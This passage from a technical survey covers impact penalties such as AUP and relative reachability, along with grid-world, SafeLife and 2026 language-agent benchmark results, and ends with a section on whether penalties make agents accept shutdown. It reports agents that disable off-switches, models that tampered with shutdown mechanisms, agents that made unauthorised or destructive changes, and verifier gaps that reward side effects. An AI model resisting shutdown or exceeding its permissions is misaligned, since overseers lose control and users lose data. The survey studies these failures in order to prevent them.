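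The case for random goals rests on experiments in small worlds, because the convergence proof shows that the agent will learn the penalty but not that the penalty protects the true goal. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes this work and describes that protection as a hope. Turner and colleagues speculated that a small set of somewhat relevant goals would work in worlds that an agent can only partly observe. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the learned Q-values as the auxiliary set when they give it a more ambitious job. The agent would then be sensitive to anything that affected vases, cleanliness or equipment, without a list of forbidden acts. But the designers would need to know roughly which activities matter.

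### What the agent compares its actions with

The AUP formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Earlier designs used other baselines, which can give an agent reasons to act strangely.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Unwanted incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Blocking changes that it did not cause |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the results of its own task |
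| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent did nothing at this step | Ignoring delayed effects it has already set in motion |

A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates the result with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is called *interference*.

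The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes a problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. In the baseline world the vase is broken, so the agent receives a penalty for every step the vase remains intact. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase off the belt. It can keep its 50 points and avoid most of this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is the *offsetting* mentioned earlier.

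Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it lifts the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a model to predict what will happen if it drops the vase and then does nothing, and compares this with doing nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at one later time, while *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* combines all later times, with less weight on distant ones. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers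 to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that rollouts misjudge any action that needs a follow-up. For example, an agent considering a jump would have to evaluate it as if it would do nothing to land safely.

Rollouts also fail to make an agent clean up after itself. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the rollout includes the broken vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty. AUP would even penalize the agent again for closing the door, because saving the vase changes what the agent can achieve.

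*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by that paper's lead author, Victoria Krakovna, gives a more serious case. A self-driving agent has accelerated along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. The car now keeps moving by default, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to brake. Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. In the door example, the broken vase counts against opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default outcome.

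Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect was the purpose of the task. People wanted the vase off the belt, but they wanted the door open only so that the agent could leave. Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. She also suggests rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back. When rewards are rare, designers could instead reset the baseline each time the agent earns one.

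Lindner and colleagues object to continuing to reward the agent after it finishes the task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for other side effects. Many tasks have no definite end, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal model to identify which later events result from completing the task. The agent would leave those events alone and could undo its other effects. They have no general version of this method for tasks without a clear end state, and they regard offsetting as unsolved.

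Inaction can also cause harm. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have ruined them anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but this requires designers to define a sensible default for each task. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic world even ordinary movements eventually change the weather, so every action may look drastic. A large penalty then stops the agent from doing anything, while a small one may not prevent real harm. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two specific futures.

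### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses access to states, where AUP uses rewards. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one that the agent can never reach has 0.

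The simplest penalty would be the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred for the same price. *Relative reachability* instead averages the lost access over all states. If the world has $m$ possible states, $x$ is the current one and $b$ is the baseline, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(0,\;\mathcal{R}(b;y)-\mathcal{R}(x;y)\bigr).$$

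In a test case, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Both moves prevent the agent from returning exactly to the starting state, but pushing the box into the corner makes many more states unreachable, so it has the larger penalty.

The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. If we ignore travel time and a state only records which vases are broken, breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second cuts off half of the remaining states, which adds 0.25, and breaking a third adds 0.125. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore only about twice the penalty for breaking one. AUP's scaling term would correct this by dividing each loss by what the agent can still achieve, so each broken vase would add the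 same penalty.

Both methods compare values in the current state with values in the baseline state. Relative reachability is close to AUP with one auxiliary goal for each state, except that it counts only losses. It takes a lot of computation because the agent has to estimate the distance between every pair of states, and a world with a thousand states has a million pairs. AUP needs one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal. Relative reachability also weights all states equally. The paper suggests learning weights for the states from human feedback, which would bring human values back into the measure.

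### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from a reason to care about side effects: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards, in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete a task that nobody has assigned yet. Each possible task $i$ is to reach some goal state and has a probability $F(i)$. In state $s$, the extra reward is

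$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\bigr],$$

where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to complete task $i$, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, as if the task had that chance of ending at each step.

This resembles the earlier example of the kitchen robot, which kept its dough because its owner might ask for either of two dishes. Turner's dissertation likewise describes the side-effect problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after it has begun to act. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its average performance over the plausible objectives.

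On its own, the extra reward encourages interference. In the sushi restaurant, some future tasks involve the dish, so the agent gets more reward if the customer doesn't eat it. The paper defines an interference incentive as existing when some policy would earn more than the default policy even without the reward for the current task. Suppose a world will change irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the change keeps both states available, and it yields more reward whenever $F(0)>(1-\gamma)F(1)$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent interferes unless tasks in state 1 are at least ten times as likely as tasks in state 0.

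To remove this incentive, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. The discounted value of task $i$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state. Suppose the reference agent needs 3 steps. If the real agent needs 5, the task is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If it needs 3, the task is worth 0.73, and getting there in 1 step would earn nothing more. If the reference agent can never complete the task, because the customer has eaten the sushi, the task is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. Departing from the default can only lower the extra reward, so in a world without chance events the agent has no reason to interfere. In such a world the method creates the same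 incentives as relative reachability.

This is harder when events are random. If a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase, the agent shouldn't stop them on that occasion or break the vase on the other nine. It therefore has to compare its actions with what would have happened on the same occasion under the default policy, not with an average. A simulator can replay the same random events for this comparison, which isn't possible in the real world. Designers also have to supply the default policy, and the paper leaves open how they should choose it.

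### Whose options the agent preserves

All three methods measure what the *agent* can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which develops ways to stop an agent from harming people in its care, notes that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. Protecting these often protects people's options too, since both depend on working machines and clear floors. But a robot that doesn't breathe could fill the factory with poisonous gas and still stack pallets as well as before. If the set of auxiliary goals included one that depended on healthy workers, the gas would change the agent's measured ability to achieve it.

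Distance has a similar effect. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner wrote that vases on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's calculation of attainable values. He thought a full solution to side effects would need some account of what things mean to people, partly for this reason and partly because no neutral measure can determine how many pigeons are worth a cat. He mainly hoped impact measures could stop an AI from seeking catastrophic amounts of power, which he thought might not require such an account.

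Preserving options may also do less to limit the impact of a sufficiently powerful agent, since Naiff and Goel observe that such an agent can take drastic actions and still be able to reach the old states. An agent that can rebuild any vase loses few options by smashing them all. AUP penalises gains in power, but Naiff and Goel cite work by Armstrong showing that an agent can get around this by building a second agent. The second agent's abilities don't appear in the first one's Q-values unless the first controls it.

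An agent could accurately measure how much it changes the world and still not know which changes are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of oxygen, so the AI prefers the toxic one. No setting of $\lambda$ solves this, because the AI either keeps that preference or, if the penalty is high enough, shuts down the plant. AUP's auxiliary goals could distinguish toxic waste from oxygen if designers chose goals that reflected what people value, but designers could get those goals wrong too.

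## What these agents did in tests, and how often current agents cause side effects

The evidence that AUP prevents damage comes from simulations, where researchers can run the same task with and without its penalty and compare the side effects.

### Grid worlds with one thing to break

Turner and colleagues first tested AUP in 2019, in grid worlds with a few dozen states. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and in most worlds it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell within 20 steps. Each world also offered one way to cause a side effect, which did not affect the reward. When the researchers scored the agent, they subtracted 2 points for the side effect, a penalty the agent never observed. Reaching the goal therefore scored 1 without the side effect and −1 with it, while doing nothing scored 0.

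The table compares an ordinary Q-learning agent, an agent with a relative reachability penalty, and an AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| World | Side effect | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crate blocks the way to the goal | Pushing it into a corner for good | Caused it | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| A person paces across the way | Bumping into the person | Caused it | Avoided it | Avoided it |
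| A vase is about to fall off a belt | Rescuing it, then putting it back | Avoided it | Caused it | Avoided it |
| A pallet moves towards a person | Blocking the pallet | Avoided it | Avoided it | Avoided it |

(The next section takes up a fifth world, which contained an off-switch.)

The ordinary agent did well with the vase and the pallet because it had no penalty to reduce. Those two tests check whether an impact penalty creates new faults. The relative reachability agent put the vase back because it used the inaction baseline, under which the vase breaks. When Turner and colleagues gave the AUP agent the same baseline, it put the vase back too, and with a starting-state baseline it blocked the pallet. They expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and also penalised gains in ability. The results therefore support AUP's choice of baseline, but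 not the claim that attainable utilities are a better measure than access to states.

A simpler AUP agent that had no model of the world and learned by trial and error also passed these four tests. By default it had 30 random auxiliary goals, though about five were enough in the crate world. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes and acted at random for the first 4,000, so it had many chances to get the crate stuck in the corner during training.

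The weight $\lambda$ had to stay within limits. When $\lambda$ was small, the agent began pushing the crate into the corner again. When it was above 1, the agent never went to the goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, and after that the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for the final step was therefore as large as the agent's total ability to achieve them. Dividing one by the other gives exactly 1, so finishing was worth

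$$R_{\text{AUP}} = 1-\lambda.$$

At the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, that is 0.33, which is still better than nothing. Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent became useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that this procedure might take an agent straight from inaction to disaster, but the crate world had a safe range in between.

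The discount factor also affected performance. When it was low, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even an ordinary step changed them and led to a large penalty. The best discount factor in the crate world was about 0.996. When it was closer to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values and performed worse.

### SafeLife

A year later, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a much harder test suite by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can develop in chaotic ways. The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It can also disturb a moving pattern just by approaching, because no cell appears or dies in the eight squares around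 the agent.

The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Its reward did not depend on the green cells, which stood for things people would want left alone. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the side-effect score.

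SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could not feasibly learn to pursue a goal that gave each state its own random reward. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal with more structure. Training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. An *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, learned to summarise each view as a single number.
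2. That number became the auxiliary reward, and another network spent a million steps learning its Q-values.
3. The agent trained on its task, usually for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for actions that changed those Q-values.

Nobody chose what the number should represent, so nobody deliberately put information about green cells into the auxiliary goal. The next table compares the AUP agent with an agent that used the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a penalty.

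| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 27.8% of the ordinary agent's |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the ordinary agent's | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, by very different amounts. The best figure, 27.8%, comes from the only task on which the researchers had tuned their settings. When they reran this task with new sets of levels, AUP had just over half of the ordinary agent's side effects and 98% of its reward. They also tested the agents on their training levels. In further runs, side effects tended to increase with more training levels, although AUP still caused fewer than the ordinary agent.

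It is surprising that a penalty could raise the reward. AUP learned faster than the ordinary agent once the penalty started, so Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty also helped the agent learn the task, but they did not establish how.

They also tested a cruder penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. On two tasks, it prevented more side effects than AUP, but this is less impressive because nothing in those levels changed unless the agent changed it, which made the penalty nearly the same as the side-effect score. It also reduced reward more than AUP did. An AUP agent could push a crate aside with little penalty because it could push the crate back, while the crude penalty applied for as long as the crate was out of place. On the task where yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the crude penalty wandered and usually earned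 no reward.

Agents with more auxiliary goals had fewer side effects in the grid worlds, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who did not explain it. One possible reason is that they kept the one-number summary when they added goals, so each extra goal seems to have rewarded the same number, at most on a different scale. Such goals would add no information about what the agent could damage, but each would need its own network to estimate Q-values, and those estimates would have their own errors. If so, the result is weak evidence about what four or eight truly different goals would do. Longer summaries did allow for different goals, but the agent found those goals harder to learn, and side effects usually increased with the length of the summary.

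Turner and colleagues raised $\lambda$ slowly during training, from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent could first learn its task and then learn to do it with less damage. If the penalty is too large too early, the agent simply learns to do nothing. With a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 it became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. (These numbers aren't comparable with the 0.67 used in the grid worlds, because the SafeLife version averaged the penalty over the auxiliary goals and did not divide it by what the agent could achieve.)

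### What language-model agents change without permission

Language-model agents now answer email, edit files and run commands for people. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured how often such agents change things they shouldn't. None of the models they tested calculates auxiliary Q-values or has an impact penalty, as an AUP agent does, so the results show how common side effects are without a penalty but not whether AUP would prevent them.

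*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, its designers listed the changes that the user's request permits. A program then replays what the agent did and looks for anything else. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made, the side effects are

$$W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}),$$

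meaning everything in $W$ that is in neither of the other two sets. $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ allows for a little automatic bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. An impact penalty counts the requested change as impact too. SABench avoids that difficulty, but only because someone has written down the permissions for every task.

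In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's email complaining about a slow service. A support ticket about the same complaint is open in another system. Four of the eleven models tested answered the email and then commented on the ticket without being asked.

Each model tried every task once, and the models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on the 45 tasks with ambiguous requests and 8.4% on the other 156. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they often picked one email and forwarded it.

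The agents succeeded in 89.2% of runs overall, and 12.8% of the successful runs included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure is somewhat misleading because every run on an ambiguous task counts as successful by default. On the unambiguous tasks alone, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

The share of runs in which models made unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Success at the task was a poor guide to the rate of these side effects. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 23.9%. Gemini had the lowest rate, but it also asked an unnecessary question and left the work undone on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, more often than any other model.

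These rates depend on what counts as permission. Three people who had not seen the program's verdicts judged 106 of the possible changes. They had no clear majority on 28, and on the other 78 the majority agreed with the program 72 times. If only changes visible to outsiders count, such as an email to a customer, the overall rate halves to 7.6%. SABench doesn't measure how much harm a change does, so a stray comment on a ticket counts as much as a confidential email to the wrong client.

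A general impact penalty would probably miss many of these mistakes. When the agent misjudges which of Alice's two emails the user meant, forwarding the wrong one changes the world about as much as forwarding the right one. A penalty large enough to prevent the mistake might also stop the agent from forwarding the right email.

Telling agents to ask first works better, but they complete fewer tasks. On 115 of the tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before doing anything visible to outsiders or changing something the user had not named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, and the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. For instance, the share of GPT-5.4's runs with unauthorised changes fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, and its success rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%.

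Coding agents can do more lasting damage, because they run commands that delete files or change who can read them. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which such an agent completes a harmless task but also does harm. In one, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same lines twice if it is run again. An agent prevented duplicates by emptying the file it had copied from. The merged file was correct, but the user had lost the original of the copied file.

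To find such cases, language models made small changes to 200 ordinary coding tasks. They revised each task up to five times, stopping when the agent attempting it passed the original test of success but failed a new test for harm. This produced 1,046 cases. The same models rated the cases for quality, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 rated highest. They then tried these on four stronger models that had played no part in the search.

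| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with harm | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| **Average** | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Every task in the set had already led another model to cause damage, so the 58.2% average shows how often stronger models cause damage on tasks where weaker ones did. It doesn't estimate how often coding agents do harm in everyday work. The fairness of some tasks is also debatable. Human reviewers accepted 84% of a sample of 25 as fair tests.

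### Training and penalties for language-model agents

Developers often train these agents with rewards from programs that check whether a task succeeded. If the program ignores side effects, training does not discourage them. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the checking programs of two well-known benchmarks by adding mistakes to correct runs. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers who owe money for a dinner. Abrich sent one of the requests twice, and the run still passed. At least three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes this one, and all three would give full reward to a run with the duplicate request.

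Repeating the last action changed stored data in 5 of the 16 kinds of AppWorld task that Abrich examined, and the checks missed it in 2 of those 5. WorkArena, in which agents fill in forms in a web browser, has a similar gap. When its check ran only once, after the agent had submitted the form, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Both benchmarks caught every confirmed case of missing or incorrect work. Abrich chose the mistakes after reading the programs' code, so these counts don't show how common such gaps are. The AppWorld gap was easy to close. Checking the number of new requests or songs rejected all the duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

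These rewards are proxies that omit part of what people want. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an agent lowers an omitted attribute because doing so frees resources to increase the proxy. Sending a duplicate payment request frees no resources and doesn't change the reward, so training wouldn't teach an agent to send duplicates or correct one that already did.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) took account of side effects in the training examples. They built a simulated office in which each tool is labeled by what it does: calculate something, read data, make a change that the agent can correct later, or do something irreversible, such as sending an email. The labels allow a program to check whether an agent follows three rules. The agent must get confirmation before doing anything irreversible, must not repeat an action that would create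 a duplicate, and must read data before changing it.

Before training, a small model with 4 billion parameters took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and changed unrelated items in 10% of the tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it broke none of the rules and completed 99.4% of the tasks. But it asked for confirmation much less often when it was moved to an online shop with unfamiliar tools. It had apparently learned which tools required confirmation rather than which kinds of effect did. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. Kovalenko and Redchych also tried training the model against examples of bad actions, but this brought no improvement beyond that from further training on good ones.

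A penalty during training can also reduce side effects if the designers can list them. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) rewarded an agent for completing its task and penalised each action that broke a fixed rule, such as destructive file deletion. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that score above average. If every attempt fails, a reward for success alone gives them all the same score, and the agent learns nothing. The penalty gives destructive failures lower scores than careful ones, so the agent can still learn from them.

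Li and Shi tested this with another 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. With the penalty, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. The model rarely completed a task with or without the penalty (9.7% and 12.2% of the time), so this test can't show whether a capable agent would stay useful. In simpler simulated tasks, though, agents kept a high success rate while breaking almost no rules. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. The SafeLife agent had stopped moving for much the same reason when $\lambda$ was too high.

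This penalty covers only the actions on its list, whereas AUP was meant to work without one. Reinforcement learning researchers are still working on more general penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, compares each action's Q-values with those of doing nothing, as AUP does, but penalises only negative effects.

Overman and Bayati, whose self-adjusting penalty weight came up earlier, adapted the form of AUP's penalty to language models. A panel of smaller models scores each action and a safe default, and these scores replace the Q-values. The penalty applies when the agent chooses an action, not during training.

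The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions by how well they served the game's goal. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no option to do nothing, so the default was whichever action broke the fewest ethical rules. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. A violation counts only if the agent could have avoided it.

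| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% with no clear loss of reward. With the strictest target, the agent earned little more than it would have by always taking the safest action. In the coding test mentioned earlier, weaker models also restrained a stronger agent that had been told to insert security flaws.

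These figures rely on a language model's judgement twice, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also decided what counted as a violation. The penalty also differs from AUP's because it comes from a panel that scores honesty and fairness, not from an estimate of what the agent could still achieve after each action. The panel's designers had to decide in advance which values it should protect, whereas AUP tried to avoid that decision by using random goals.

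## Whether an impact penalty makes an agent accept being switched off

An agent earns no reward while it is off, so it has an incentive to stop people from switching it off. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter et al. in which some AI models with access to tools tampered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. An impact penalty can outweigh the incentive to avoid shutdown, but only if it counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses.

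### Why gains have to count

Suppose the widget robot's owners will switch it off at the end of the hour unless it jams the switch, and jamming takes no time away from its work. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every hour the robot is on. At a discount factor of 0.9, doing nothing is worth 1 under this goal, because the robot has one hour left. Jamming the switch is worth 10, because the robot then runs forever.

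AUP treats this gain of 9 as impact. It divides the gain by what the robot could achieve by doing nothing, which is 1, and multiplies the result by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 3, as in the paint example, the penalty for jamming the switch is 27. The widgets the robot could make after this hour are worth only 9, so it leaves the switch alone.

A penalty on losses alone would be max(0, 1 − 10) = 0, so the robot would jam the switch. Designers could easily overlook this, since nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because people also have to remain able to correct the agent. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid deactivation has gained ability compared with being off.

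AUP also discourages the robot from switching itself off. If the owners mean to leave it running, doing nothing is worth 10 and shutting down at the end of the hour is worth 1, a loss of 9. This matters because an agent should neither block nor force its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues require this, as does *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

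The auxiliary goal doesn't have to be about staying on. Turner later proved that in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. This is usually a reason to worry about AI agents, but here it helps, because blocking a shutdown counts as a large change even when the auxiliary goals are random. This works only if the auxiliary rewards stop when the agent is off. If a goal rewards a clean floor whether or not the robot is running, a shutdown barely counts as a change.

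Penalising gains in an agent's abilities can discourage useful work. A robot that repairs a broken conveyor belt also becomes more able to achieve its auxiliary goals, so it is penalised for the repair. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of work at DeepMind, notes that penalising both gains and losses can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses alone.

### The Correction world

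Turner and colleagues tested whether an impact penalty makes an agent accept shutdown in a grid world called Correction. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal cell, but the episode ends after two steps unless it disables an off-switch by touching it. A yellow light appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and fail the task, which scores 0. Disabling the switch and reaching the goal scores −1, as with the side effects in the other worlds.

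| Agent | What it compares its action with | Changes it penalises | Disabled the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Doing nothing from this step on | Gains and losses | No |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Never having acted | Gains and losses | No |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | The start of the episode | Gains and losses | Yes |
| Decrease-only AUP | Doing nothing from this step on | Losses | Yes |
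| Relative reachability | Never having acted | Losses | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Doing nothing for one step | Gains and losses | Yes |
| Ordinary agent | Nothing | None | Yes |

Relative reachability and decrease-only attainable utility preservation (AUP) failed to make the agent accept shutdown because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce what the agent can do. The inaction baseline worked because an agent that had never acted would be off by the third step, so staying on counts as a change.

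Correction can't distinguish an agent that accepts shutdown from one that never does anything, since both get the best score. Full AUP completed its tasks in the other grid worlds with the same settings, which is evidence that it isn't simply inactive. Correction also doesn't test whether an agent would cause its own shutdown.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a DeepMind paper, reports separate runs of the same world. With the inaction baseline, the versions of AUP and relative reachability that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and the versions that penalised all differences did not. The researchers tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best for each design, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures. They had no results for the stepwise baseline that full AUP uses, because their method of computing rollouts didn't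 suit this world.

With the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, while all of DeepMind's agents left it alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. The DeepMind researchers also report that their result for the inaction baseline did not hold in another off-switch test, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. They don't explain why, but it may be because a stuck agent can still collect some auxiliary reward where it stands, so being stuck looks less different from being active.

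### Why comparing a single step fails

Model-free AUP disabled the switch even though it penalises gains. This happened because it compares acting now with waiting for just one step. The auxiliary Q-value is calculated as if the agent devotes itself to the auxiliary goal after that step, and the best way to achieve almost any goal is to disable the switch while there is still time. The agent therefore stays on under both options.

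Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the auxiliary goal of being on, which pays 1 per step. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. They give the values at the first step as

$$Q(\text{disable})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad Q(\varnothing)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At their discount factor of 0.996, these are 250 and 249, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. Comparing disabling with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250. (The figure of 249 gives the waiting agent no reward for the first step. By the paper's own definition of the goal, the agent is on during that step and should earn 1, which makes the two values equal and the penalty zero.)

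The inaction rollout described earlier fixes this. Full AUP predicts what happens if the agent disables the switch and then does nothing until step nine, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. In the first future the agent is still on and can achieve 250, while in the second it is off and can achieve nothing.

This difference is enough to change the agent's choice. Reaching the goal earns 1, but also ends the episode, which costs $\lambda$ after scaling. Ignoring the slight effect of discounting, disabling the switch and reaching the goal is worth about

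$$1-\lambda \;\text{ with the one-step comparison},\qquad 1-2\lambda \;\text{ with the rollout}.$$

At the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, disabling the switch is worth 0.33 to the one-step agent and −0.34 to the agent with rollouts. Accepting shutdown is worth 0, so only the one-step agent disables the switch.

### How easily the behaviour changes

These estimates also suggest that full AUP would disable the switch if $\lambda$ fell below about 0.5. Model-free AUP and the starting-state version left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, where reaching the goal was no longer worth the penalty. Turner and colleagues had suggested starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In Correction, this would be a mistake, because the agent starts disabling its switch at the same $\lambda$ at which it first completes its task.

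The rollout must also be long enough to cover the relevant events, though the results did not otherwise depend on its exact length. A nine-step rollout would miss a shutdown planned for step twenty. At step nine the agent would still be on in both futures, with time left to disable the switch, so disabling it early would incur little or no penalty. An agent whose owners may switch it off next week needs a model that predicts their behaviour at least that far ahead.

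Even a good forecast may not be enough. Suppose the widget robot's owners will switch it off at the end of the hour with probability $p$, and otherwise never will. Doing nothing is then worth $10-9p$ under the goal of being on, and jamming the switch is still worth 10. Jamming saves widgets worth $9p$ on average, so the penalty prevents it only if

$$\lambda\,\frac{9p}{10-9p}>9p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda>10-9p.$$

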